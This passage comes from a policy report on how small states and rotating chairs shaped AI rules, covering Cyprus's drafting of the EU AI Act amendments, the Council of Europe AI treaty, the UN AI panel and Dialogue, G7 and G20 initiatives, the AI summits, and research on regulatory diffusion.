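The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission wanted it to be the only supervisor of AI systems built on these models when the same company makes both the system and the model, as with many chatbots. The Commission also wanted the Office to supervise AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and planned to set out the Office's enforcement powers later in an implementing act.

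Cyprus's first draft removed critical infrastructure, such as energy networks, from the AI Office's remit and wrote the Office's powers into the law. The second draft, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), a note of 13 February, gave national authorities more say and allowed the Office to hand cases to them. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that the first draft required the Office to open proceedings on reasonable suspicion, while the second only permitted it to investigate.

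Many governments still objected. Austria insisted that police, border and court systems stay under independent national supervision. The Netherlands made a similar request and warned that nobody could act if the Office chose not to. Germany wanted to protect its financial supervisors. Estonia called the Office's exclusive role "legally questionable" and wanted to limit it to cross-border cases. Ireland, where the largest platforms have their European headquarters, wanted the Office to act on platforms only if the home country's regulator had not.

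The third draft left law enforcement, border management, courts and financial institutions to national authorities, and the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) of 6 March explains these exceptions. They survived into the final law, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Ireland did not get its version of the platform rule. The exceptions thus reflect the wish of large and small governments to keep their own supervisors in charge. Although the exceptions limited the AI Office's role, the Council also gave it detailed inspection powers, including access to companies' premises and data, on a firmer legal basis than the Commission had proposed.

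### Industrial AI

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to AI in products covered by 12 EU laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. For products under a second group of laws, including those on aircraft, the EU has to write similar requirements into the product law first. Orgalim, an association of European technology manufacturers, proposed moving all 12 laws into the second group, and the Parliament later adopted the same demand.

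Cyprus told ambassadors on 17 April that there was "no support in the Council" for this (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), and recorded "near unanimous opposition" after they met on 22 April. Both phrases are Cyprus's own summary as chair. In February, Finland had seen arguments on both sides and supported moving the laws on medical devices. A Reuters report, *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (Foo, 2026), cited people close to the talks who blamed some countries as well as some lawmakers for insisting on exemptions. The opposition may therefore have been less united than the summary suggests.

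The presidency offered the Parliament a package of smaller concessions, which it said built on suggestions from some delegations. Two parts resemble German requests that the March drafts had not met. The first limits the AI Act where a product law already has similar requirements for AI. Germany had wanted this limit to apply automatically, and Spain had supported it only if the product law was equally detailed. Under the package, the Commission has to decide when the conditions are met. The second spares companies from managing risks that their AI system does not affect. Germany's ideas became more useful to the Council once it needed something to offer the Parliament.

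The trilogue of 28 April failed after 12 hours. Two days later the presidency sent ambassadors a second note, also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2026). The presidency described its package as "very generous", reported that the Parliament had briefly seemed about to accept it, and asked governments how much further they would go.

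| Option | Further step towards the Parliament |
|---|---|
| A | None beyond the package |
| B | The Commission must settle overlaps with product laws by August 2027, including those on quality management |
| C | As B, but also covering the duties of suppliers, importers and others |
| D | Move machinery into the second group |

The final law follows option D for machinery. The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission can instead add requirements for high-risk AI under the machinery law. The other 11 laws stay where they were, with the mechanism for resolving overlaps. The Parliament got one of the 12 transfers it wanted. La Moncloa presents the result as a success for Spain, which had opposed any transfer because it saw this as deregulation.

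Cyprus had some influence because it wrote the list of options. Its note of 17 April, before the failed trilogue, had already included machinery as a possible transfer. Finland would have moved medical devices, but the second note did not offer that option. Ambassadors could have refused all four options or suggested others, but they started from the chair's list, as governments had when Czechia offered them four definitions of AI in 2022. The choice of machinery may still have come from someone else. Germany had asked for special treatment for machinery makers in February, and any Council offer needed the Parliament's agreement.

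### Where the chair had a choice

In ordinary drafting, Cyprus mostly chose among requests from other governments. Comments on its second draft were due on 26 February, and they show which requests Cyprus took up a week later.

| Request | From | Third draft, 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| Leave police, border and court systems to national authorities | Austria, Netherlands | Accepted |
| Leave the financial sector to its national supervisors | Germany | Accepted |
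| Involve national authorities when the AI Office needs access to public bodies' systems | Poland | Accepted in similar form |
| Delay the deadline for national "sandboxes", where companies test AI under a regulator's supervision | Hungary, Italy | Accepted: December 2027 |
| Publish guidance on monitoring AI after its sale by June 2027 instead of December | Malta, Slovenia | September 2027 |
| Set a 12-month delay for all high-risk duties | Germany | Not accepted |
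| Let the AI Office act on platforms only after the home regulator fails to | Ireland | Not accepted |

A country's size does not explain which requests succeeded. Malta, the smallest member, got half of the change it wanted by pointing out that the guidance would otherwise appear on the day companies had to follow it. Germany had one request accepted and one refused. Most of the accepted requests were easy for other governments to accept, since each either kept powers at the national level or gave everyone more time. The Parliament later brought the sandbox deadline forward to August 2027.

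One change seems to have come from the presidency or the Council's lawyers rather than from a government's request. The Commission wanted voluntary agreements with member states to govern the testing of AI in aircraft and similar products under real-world conditions. Cyprus replaced these agreements with conditions written into the law, arguing that the EU could not lawfully leave such essential rules to a contract. Lawyers from all three institutions reviewed the new version, and the negotiators provisionally agreed to it in April.

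As chair, Cyprus had more freedom over the order of business. It kept the ban on deepfakes out of three drafts, which let it settle most of the text before opening a question that could have delayed it. Adding the ban in the last week also left opponents little time to organise. Cyprus may have planned this, or it may only have been waiting for legal advice and German support. Cyprus was also partly responsible for the speed of the talks. It aimed for a mandate by March or April, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council launches technical work on simplifying AI Act*, and had one after ten weeks. But Denmark had already started the discussion, and on 25 February the ambassadors themselves asked for a quick deal.

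### Small states and deregulation

Šitera and Eberle argue that small, digitally advanced states drove the Digital Omnibus. If those states had also controlled the Council's work on its AI part, the Council would probably have loosened the Commission's text further. Instead, the Council tightened the text on several points.

| Issue | Commission's proposal | Cyprus's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Systems on the high-risk list that the company itself judges not to be high-risk | No registration | Registration with a shorter form |
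| Using sensitive personal data to find bias | Allowed where necessary | Allowed where strictly necessary |
| Simpler quality rules for small companies | Also open to firms belonging to larger groups | Closed to these firms, as in the 2024 Act |

Large states as well as small ones wanted fewer rules. France asked Cyprus to return to the Commission's text on documenting systems that companies judge not to be high-risk, and Sweden wanted to abolish their registration altogether. Both wanted looser conditions for using sensitive data. Ireland and Italy welcomed the return of registration. Sweden and Ireland both belong to the D9+, so that group did not act as a bloc. Slovenia wanted every company that develops or uses AI to keep training its staff, a duty the Commission had proposed to remove. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reports that Poland, Portugal, Luxembourg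 and Latvia asked for more safeguards on sensitive data.

Cyprus's drafts were stricter than the Commission's text but looser than the law already in force. They restored parts of the 2024 Act, but postponed its main duties by up to 16 months and shortened the registration form. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates and had hoped for deeper cuts, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly bought time. The Council records contain little about who persuaded the Commission to propose the package. The D9+ may have had more influence at that earlier stage.

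### One file with a deadline

The chair's task was easier because nearly every government wanted the postponement, and without a deal the high-risk duties would have started in August. As in the seven-state example, a worse fallback widens the range of texts that can pass. Finland disliked adding the ban but would have lost more if the package had failed. The Parliament used the same pressure to extract the concession on machinery.

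Cyprus chaired work on the AI and data parts of the Omnibus in the same months, which allows a rough comparison. The data part had no such deadline, and Cyprus could not get a mandate for it. This suggests that the deadline helped the AI part more than the chair's skill did, although the data proposal was also broader and more divisive. Other simplification packages also moved quickly. By mid-June, according to the Council of the EU, the Council and the Parliament had finished or provisionally agreed six of the ten packages the Commission presented in 2025, as well as the AI part of the seventh.

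The case is also a weak test of whether a chair shifts a law towards its own interests, because Cyprus had no large AI company to protect and no recorded position on the disputed clauses. A government with more at stake, such as Ireland on personal data, might use the same control over options and timing differently. The written comments also leave out what delegations told the chair in private, and bargaining theory attributes much of a chair's advantage to that information.

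### Who led at each step

| Step | Deepfake ban | AI Office's powers | Industrial AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the issue | Spain and France | Commission | Industry and the Parliament |
| Setting the timetable | Cyprus, under the August deadline | Denmark, then Cyprus, under the same deadline | Cyprus and the Parliament, under the same deadline |
| Drafting the text | Spain and France, then Cyprus with the Parliament | Commission; Cyprus, using requests from Austria, the Netherlands, Germany and others | Cyprus, with ideas from Germany, in response to the Parliament |
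| Deciding | Council and Parliament | Council and Parliament | Council and Parliament |
| Carrying the rule abroad | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

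## Negotiation records outside the EU: chairs, hosts and sponsors

Cyprus could only amend what the Commission had proposed. Most AI talks outside the EU have no equivalent of the Commission, so the chair or host usually writes the first draft. A small state in that role has more control over the opening text than it would have in Brussels. Governments usually adopt the result by consensus, which lets a large state weaken the text by threatening to stay out.

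Many small states take no part in negotiating international AI rules. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI checked which countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, the declaration of the first AI summit and the group drafting the Council of Europe's treaty. The seven members of the G7 had joined all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none.

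### Elected chairs in trade and environmental talks

Tallberg also studied chairs in world trade negotiations and UN environmental conferences, and finds that they too broker deals by consulting parties privately and working from a single negotiating text. In 1991, after years of deadlock, Arthur Dunkel, the head of the trade body GATT, issued a complete draft treaty, and governments based the agreement that founded the World Trade Organization largely on it. At Kyoto in 1997, the Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada-Oyuela led delegates through the climate protocol clause by clause on the final night of negotiations.

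These bodies mostly elect their chairs, so governments can pick someone they expect to be fair. By Tallberg's reasoning, an elected chair should be less free than a rotating one to favour their own government. In 2002 World Trade Organization members limited chairs further by asking them to report either a consensus or the differing positions, which discourages chairs from presenting their own compromise as the group's view.

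### A Swiss chair and the Council of Europe's treaty

In April 2022 Thomas Schneider, deputy director of Switzerland's communications office, became chair of the committee negotiating the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. The 46 member states had votes, while the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel were observers that could speak but not vote.

The opening text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), was the chair's own proposal. It changed a good deal before governments adopted the treaty two years later.

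| Issue | Chair's first draft, June 2022 | Final treaty, May 2024 | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Same coverage as public bodies | Each state decides how to address the risks they create | United States, with Canada, Japan, Britain and Israel |
| National security | Covered, with limits on some individual rights | States need not apply the treaty | EU governments |
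| Research | Covered | Mostly exempt until a system is available for use | Governments generally |
| Banned uses | Biometric identification by public authorities; social scoring for access to essential services | No list, but states can impose bans | Unclear |

The chair did not control the early timetable. Drawing on interviews with participants, Hoxtell (2025) found in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave the Commission a negotiating mandate in November 2022. Serious bargaining began the following spring. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which Schneider prepared that July with the organisation's staff, contained both clauses that governments had provisionally agreed and his own proposals.

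The sharpest dispute concerned private companies. Under "opt-out", the treaty would cover them unless a state exempted its own. Under "opt-in", it would cover only public bodies and companies working for them, unless a state chose to include other companies. The EU wanted opt-out. American negotiators insisted on opt-in, partly because Congress had passed no general AI law and the Biden administration could act only within its existing powers. They told the other negotiators that the United States could not sign otherwise. Canada, Japan and Britain backed them, and the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* also lists Israel as a supporter.

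At the end of 2023, governments were still far apart on what the Council of Europe's AI treaty should cover. The *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 18 December 2023, contains three alternative versions of the clause on scope. One covers public and private activities. Another applies the treaty to public bodies and asks governments to take "appropriate steps" on companies. The third covers both but lets governments deal with risks from companies "progressively".

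The treaty published by the Council of Europe (2024) requires each party to address the risks from companies' AI, and to declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles to companies or by "other appropriate measures". The Commission secured the requirement to make this declaration. Hoxtell classes the result as opt-in and attributes it to American influence. It is still somewhat firmer than the opt-in wording that Swissinfo's *AI regulation* described before the last round of negotiations, which would only have required governments to "seek to ensure" adequate measures. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, welcomed the treaty but regretted that it did not cover companies and public bodies equally.

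The Commission was negotiating for 27 of the 46 voting states, yet the United States, an observer without a vote, got most of what it wanted on companies. The EU had little to lose, because the AI Act would bind companies in Europe whatever the treaty required. Germany, France, Estonia, Ireland and several other EU governments also preferred a looser treaty that more countries would join to a stricter one without American participation.

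The United States wanted a stronger treaty on national security than EU governments did. Its officials argued that covering security services would keep out governments that abuse human rights, unless those governments accepted the treaty's limits. EU governments had insisted on exempting national security from the AI Act. They also refused to include it in the treaty negotiated in Strasbourg, and the United States gave way.

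### Whether the Swiss chair was neutral

Some participants blamed Schneider for the weaker text. Swissinfo quotes a Euractiv report in which unnamed sources accused him and the organisation's staff of promoting the arguments of the United States and other observers. The Swiss delegation also favoured opt-in. Schneider called the charge unfair, saying "All sides accuse me of not giving their position enough attention." He said that when in doubt he included a proposal in the draft, even if he was sure it would fail.

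The drafts partly support the Swiss chair's account. His first text covered companies fully, and the December 2023 text kept the option closest to it. Under Kleine's theory, other governments would also have had reason to discount a Swiss plea on Washington's behalf, since Switzerland wanted the same concession. The American threat not to sign was probably enough to win the concession without the chair's help.

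Schneider may have had more influence over the aim of the talks. He said the goal was a treaty that would attract as many states as possible from all regions, and that this was part of his mandate. Swissinfo points out that the committee's terms of reference required only "a global view of the subject" and inclusive consultation. Once wide membership became the measure of success, any large state that might refuse to sign gained leverage. But many governments also wanted wide membership.

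He also defended the decision to negotiate in a drafting group that included the observer states but excluded campaigners, academics and companies, arguing that delegates compromise more easily in private. Campaigners therefore had to comment, often at short notice, on compromises that governments had already made. More than 90 organisations and academics signed an open letter asking for companies to be included. They did win a duty to assess the effects of AI on human rights, and wording that security agencies exempt from the treaty must still respect international law.

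The concession on companies has so far produced signatures but little else. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories in October 2026, but only the EU had ratified. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council of Europe, to enter into force. The United States signed on the first day, but ratification would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Switzerland signed in March 2025 but has not ratified. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose instead to take "other appropriate measures".

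### Costa Rica and Spain at the UN

In September 2024 UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology, to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but left the details for later. The president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez Hernández and Maritza Chan Valverde, to lead the talks, according to *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in the consultations* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

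The two countries drafting the resolution published a first draft on 19 March 2025 and revised it four times before the Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 August. In a letter with the second revision, published by the United Nations (2025), they said they had used governments' edits and added "bridging proposals" where governments disagreed. An EU presidency works in much the same way, except that one country does the drafting. Two countries with different interests should find it harder to bias a text, since each would have to persuade the other.

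CADE, a project that helps civil society groups follow digital policy, summarises the first draft in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The final rules are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| Issue | First draft, March 2025 | Resolution, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General, plus 40 advisers elected by the Assembly | One panel of 40, recommended by the Secretary-General and appointed by the Assembly |
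| Panel's report | Annual report on research trends | Annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| First Dialogue | New York, September 2025 | Geneva, 2026, after a launch meeting in 2025 |
| Result of the Dialogue | Co-chairs' summary | Co-chairs' summary, then "common understandings" after the second Dialogue |

Governments added two limits during the negotiations. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the June revision introduced the duty to be "non-prescriptive". Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the next revision confined the resolution to non-military AI.

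The Dialogue's political result grew and then shrank. By late June the draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* describes as a contentious point. The July revision replaced this with a declaration. The two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), sent that version out under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a government objects by a deadline, and allowed about a day. Governments did not accept it as it stood, and five weeks later they adopted a version that provided only for "common understandings". The tight deadline did not help the ambassadors, because no government stood to lose much if the talks ran on. In the AI Act amendments, by contrast, delay would have brought the high-risk duties into force.

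### What the 2026 Dialogue produced

The General Assembly's president also appoints the Dialogue's two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write the summary. The co-chairs of the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, far more than had taken part in any initiative in the 2024 count.

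Tammsaar told IT-Online that he hoped the meeting would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that wrote the UN Charter. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed that the Dialogue work towards a global roadmap with steps in sequence. Instead, the meeting ended with a co-chairs' summary, which governments did not negotiate and which commits them to nothing.

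The summary finds four areas of emerging convergence, listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that governments weigh its risks and countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
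- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The resolution had put safe, secure and trustworthy AI first on its list of subjects, and one of the Dialogue's four thematic sessions dealt with it. Yet none of the four areas concerns how to test or control the most capable models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in more than 1,500 written submissions received beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The co-chairs' summary is closer to the governments' order. The co-chairs may simply have recorded accurately what most delegations cared about, as an honest broker should.

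Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants had differing views of the meeting. Several were optimistic on balance, and more than one called it the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the debate abstract. The United States sent a White House adviser, and the EU warned against a race to the bottom.

The scientific panel presented its first report in Geneva in 2026. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The "non-prescriptive" clause that governments agreed in the 2025 resolution would have made recommendations difficult anyway.

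The next session gives a very small state a larger role. In October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country of about 50,000 people, as co-chairs for the meeting in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The resolution also requires them to hold talks among governments to agree the text of the "common understandings", a task López and Tammsaar did not have. The Dialogue has no mandate beyond the 2027 session unless the Assembly renews it.

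A small state that chairs such talks and relies on a large state for chips or investment has a reason to avoid wording the large state dislikes. Costa Rica and El Salvador both joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI, after its Washington summit in late June 2026, shortly before the Geneva meeting. Germany and the EU joined then too, and nothing suggests that membership affected the co-chairs' summary.

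### Rotating chairs: the G7 and the G20

A G7 or G20 chair can easily start an initiative, but the next year's chair can drop it just as easily.

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, and at the Hiroshima summit in May the leaders started a process on generative AI. On 30 October they published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop the most advanced systems. Its 11 actions include testing for risks before release, reporting a model's limits publicly and protecting it from theft. Much of this resembles commitments that seven American companies had made to the White House in July. Japan's main contribution was to turn an American list into one that seven governments and the EU endorsed within six months.

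The code lasted beyond Japan's term because other bodies took it up. Italy continued the process as chair in 2024, the OECD began collecting companies' reports on how they follow the code in 2025, and negotiators on the EU AI Act borrowed from its list of risks. Political attention has since faded. Tanner and colleagues note that officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, under France's presidency, but the leaders' texts from the June summit in Évian did not mention the process. France used its presidency to bring the heads of AI companies into the leaders' discussions and to promote the protection of children online.

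South Africa, which chaired the G20 in 2025, had less success in passing on its work. It set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation, and the Johannesburg summit in November backed an initiative to widen Africa's access to AI. The United States boycotted the summit. When it took over the chair on 1 December, it cut the agenda to three themes: growth through less regulation, energy supply, and new technology. It left out South Africa's programme on AI governance and did not invite South Africa to take part in its G20 year.

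Japan's successors in the G7 shared its aims, and the OECD provided permanent staff to support Japan's code. South Africa's successor in the G20 opposed its aims and could drop them from the agenda without a vote. Country size explains little of this difference, since Japan and South Africa are both large compared with the states this report calls small. A small state would also risk having its aims dropped in any body whose agenda lapses every year.

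### Hosts of the AI summits

Each host of an AI summit can rename the event and choose its theme.

| Summit | Host and theme | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain: the safety of frontier AI | Declaration by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with Britain: safety, innovation and inclusivity | Safety commitments by 16 companies |
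| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India: "AI action", including investment, jobs and the public interest | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India: "AI impact", with a focus on development and access | Voluntary declaration on spreading the benefits of AI |

The theme of the AI summits moved from catastrophic risk to economic opportunity in little over two years. This change fit the hosts' interests, since France wanted investment in its AI industry and India spoke for countries that fear missing out on AI's benefits. But US attitudes changed as well. The new US vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation at the Paris summit, so a host that had kept Britain's focus on catastrophic risk might have won less support.

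The Paris result also shows the limit of a host's power. France chose the theme and the opening text, but the statement carried less weight without the United States, where most leading AI companies are based. Switzerland, which is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, will be the smallest host so far. Its officials know from the Council of Europe's treaty how much a large state can gain by threatening not to sign.

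### Austria's resolutions on autonomous weapons

Austria, with about nine million people, has shaped UN debate without holding a chair. Since 2023 it has sponsored General Assembly resolutions on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Assembly can adopt resolutions by vote, so Austria does not need the consent of states that oppose them.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | What the resolution did |
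|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Set up consultations in New York for 2025 |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Urged governments to complete the elements of an agreement, with a view to negotiations |

The resolutions passed by large majorities but are not binding. Russia voted against all three. The United States supported the first and opposed the third, after a change of administration. The main treaty talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states decide by consensus, so either country can block a result. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by 2026. In July 2026, at the opening of the Global Dialogue, he was still appealing for controls.

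Austria nevertheless kept the subject under discussion outside a forum that a few states could stall, and the New York consultations let countries that are not parties to the Geneva convention take part. In the terms used for the EU cases, Austria gained influence over the agenda and the drafting, but the states whose weapons matter most kept control of the decision.

### Texts that need no negotiation

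Singapore has avoided the need for consent by publishing guidance that nobody has to sign. In September 2024 it launched the AI Playbook for Small States with Rwanda, through a digital branch of the Forum of Small States, a group of more than 100 countries that Singapore founded at the UN in 1992. The playbook collects members' experience with AI policy, including how to train officials and find money and data. Ministries with few experts can draw on it, much as small EU governments draw on their contact with the Commission.

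In April 2025 Singapore also brought together more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including the United States and China. The resulting Singapore Consensus, published in May, sets out research priorities for assessing the risks of AI, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. Singapore chose the subject and the guests, and the scientists supplied most of the content. Because the consensus is among researchers, it did not need government approval and does not impose any duties on companies.

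Singapore could bring Chinese and American experts together partly because neither side sees it as a rival. Panke's respondents said small states in the EU have the same advantage. This does not mean that other governments will copy either text.

### Who led at each step

| Step | Council of Europe treaty | UN panel and Dialogue | Hiroshima code | Autonomous weapons resolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
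| Raising the issue | Council of Europe's ministers | UN members, in the Global Digital Compact | Japan and the other G7 leaders | Austria, in the General Assembly |
| Setting the timetable | Commission until late 2022; then the Swiss chair and governments | Costa Rica and Spain | Japan | Austria, within the Assembly's yearly session |
| Drafting the text | Swiss chair; then chiefly the United States and the Commission | Costa Rica and Spain, with limits added by other governments | G7 officials under Japan, drawing on American companies' commitments | Austria |
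| Deciding | Council of Europe's ministers | General Assembly, by consensus | G7 leaders | General Assembly, by vote |
| Carrying the rule abroad | Signatories in and beyond Europe; only the EU has ratified | Open until the 2027 session | OECD and the EU | No treaty yet |

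## Policy diffusion studies: which rules other countries copy

A chair's powers over a rule end when negotiators adopt it. Cyprus had some control over when the ban on sexual deepfakes entered the AI Act, but it can't control whether Brazil or Vietnam copies the ban. Research on policy diffusion can help a small state decide whether to pass a good law of its own or try to get a good clause into an EU law.

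### How researchers detect copying

Diffusion means that one government's choice affects another's. Fabrizio Gilardi's survey *Transnational diffusion* sorts the explanations into four mechanisms. The number varies between studies, but Biedenkopf, in *Policy Diffusion*, sees a growing consensus on these:

- Learning: a government adopts a rule because it worked elsewhere.
- Competition: a government adopts a rule, or avoids one, because its rivals for trade or investment have done so.
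- Imitation, also known as emulation: a government copies a larger or more respected one, whether or not the rule works.
- Coercion: a stronger government makes the rule a condition of something the weaker one needs.

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tested four ways that policies spread, using smoking restrictions in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. Cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with nearby cities, imitated larger ones and responded to pressure from state governments. Larger cities learned more from others and imitated less. If countries behave the same way, small states are more likely to copy a prominent law without checking whether it suits them.

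The simplest evidence is a list of adoption dates, but countries can act at the same time without copying each other. After ChatGPT appeared, many governments began writing AI rules, and their dates would cluster even if no official had read a foreign law. Event-history models deal with part of this problem. For each country and year before adoption, they estimate the probability p that the country adopts the law in that year:

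log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × (the country's own traits) + c × (share of its peers that already have the law)

If c is positive after the model accounts for traits such as income, the peers' choices seem to matter. Researchers can test different mechanisms by changing the peer group. For example, they can use export rivals to test for competition, and countries where the law had good results to test for learning.

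Researchers also compare the texts of laws. Sonnenberg (2024), in *A Regulatory Clustering of Privacy Laws*, proposes converting legal provisions into numbers so that a computer can group similar laws. But similar wording can come from a shared source. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty define AI in almost the same words because both borrowed from the OECD. An odd detail that two laws share, such as an arbitrary number, is better evidence of copying than shared vocabulary.

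### The Brussels effect and frontier models

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect in 2012. Mok's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* describes it as EU influence through market forces instead of coercion or diplomacy. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* calls the effect de facto when it spreads through companies and de jure when it spreads through foreign legislation.

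The de facto Brussels effect can lead to the de jure one. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan companies selling to the EU will comply with its AI rules and then lobby their own government to impose the same costs on competitors at home. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns that people also use the term "Brussels effect" for EU laws that apply directly to foreign companies, which involve no copying.

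Bradford argues that companies apply a jurisdiction's rules worldwide when five conditions hold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the evidence for applying these conditions to frontier AI by comparing the rules of the EU and 19 countries and territories that host no frontier developer.

| Bradford's condition | Does it hold for frontier models? |
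|---|---|
| A large market | Mostly. The EU has 450 million fairly rich consumers, but the leading developers also have large markets at home. |
| Capacity to regulate | Partly. The AI Office can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but the EU has no official technical standards for these models. |
| Strict standards | Yes. None of the other 19 in the comparison has a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. |
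| Targets that cannot move away | Partly. The rules follow EU users wherever a company trains its model, but a company can withhold a product from them. |
| A product that is costly to vary by region | It depends on the duty. |

Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation.

Researchers disagree most about the last condition. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that companies can split AI compliance by market, which they could not do with data protection. Companies rebuilt their data systems to meet the GDPR, and running a second, weaker system for other markets made no economic sense. With AI, they can use the same model everywhere and give European customers fuller documentation. Iradukunda (2025) argues, however, that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model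 itself, so a company that signs the code will follow it worldwide.

Some duties in the EU AI Act are likely to have more effect outside Europe than others. A developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities and protects its weights once, and users everywhere benefit. But it can give technical documentation only to European customers, and it can turn on a filter for illegal images only in some countries. The safety duties for the most powerful models are therefore likely to have the widest effect. Negotiators settled these in the last days of the 2023 trilogues, under Spain's presidency and partly from a Commission draft, so no small state had the main role in writing them.

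Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected a de facto effect especially at large US technology companies with high-risk systems. Nobody can test that forecast yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

### Data privacy

Privacy law is the best-documented case of diffusion. *172 countries with data privacy laws* (Greenleaf) lists every national law from Sweden's in 1973 to March 2025. On average, 3.3 countries a year passed their first law over that period, and the rate since 2020 has been 5.4. *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey) gives a lower total, so the figure depends on what counts as a law. The GDPR, which took effect in 2018, could explain the faster rate since 2020, but so could the growth of the digital economy, and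 the dates alone are not enough to tell the two effects apart.

The content of the laws is stronger evidence. In 2012 Greenleaf checked laws outside Europe for ten features, such as an independent regulator and limits on sending data abroad, that distinguished the EU's 1995 directive from weaker international guidelines. The average law had about seven of them. Many countries have since moved closer to the GDPR by amending older laws. Privacy Laws & Business reported in 2019 that every update since 2017 had strengthened the law in ways that reflected parts of the GDPR. Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* (2025) counts only 12 countries that passed their first data privacy law in 2023 and 2024, and concludes that revisions now matter more than first laws.

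CEPA, a think tank in Washington, says governments copied the European approach to data protection partly because they shared Europe's concerns and partly to keep data flowing. The EU lets personal data move freely to a country only if the Commission finds its protection "adequate", which gives other governments a material reason to copy EU rules. Albania, which wants to join the EU, passed a law in December 2024 that states its alignment with the GDPR.

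The US privacy scholar Schwartz (2019) found less coercion in the spread of EU privacy rules than this suggests. The EU negotiated with Japan and the United States individually and accepted different routes to data protection adequacy. It also borrowed privacy ideas from other countries.

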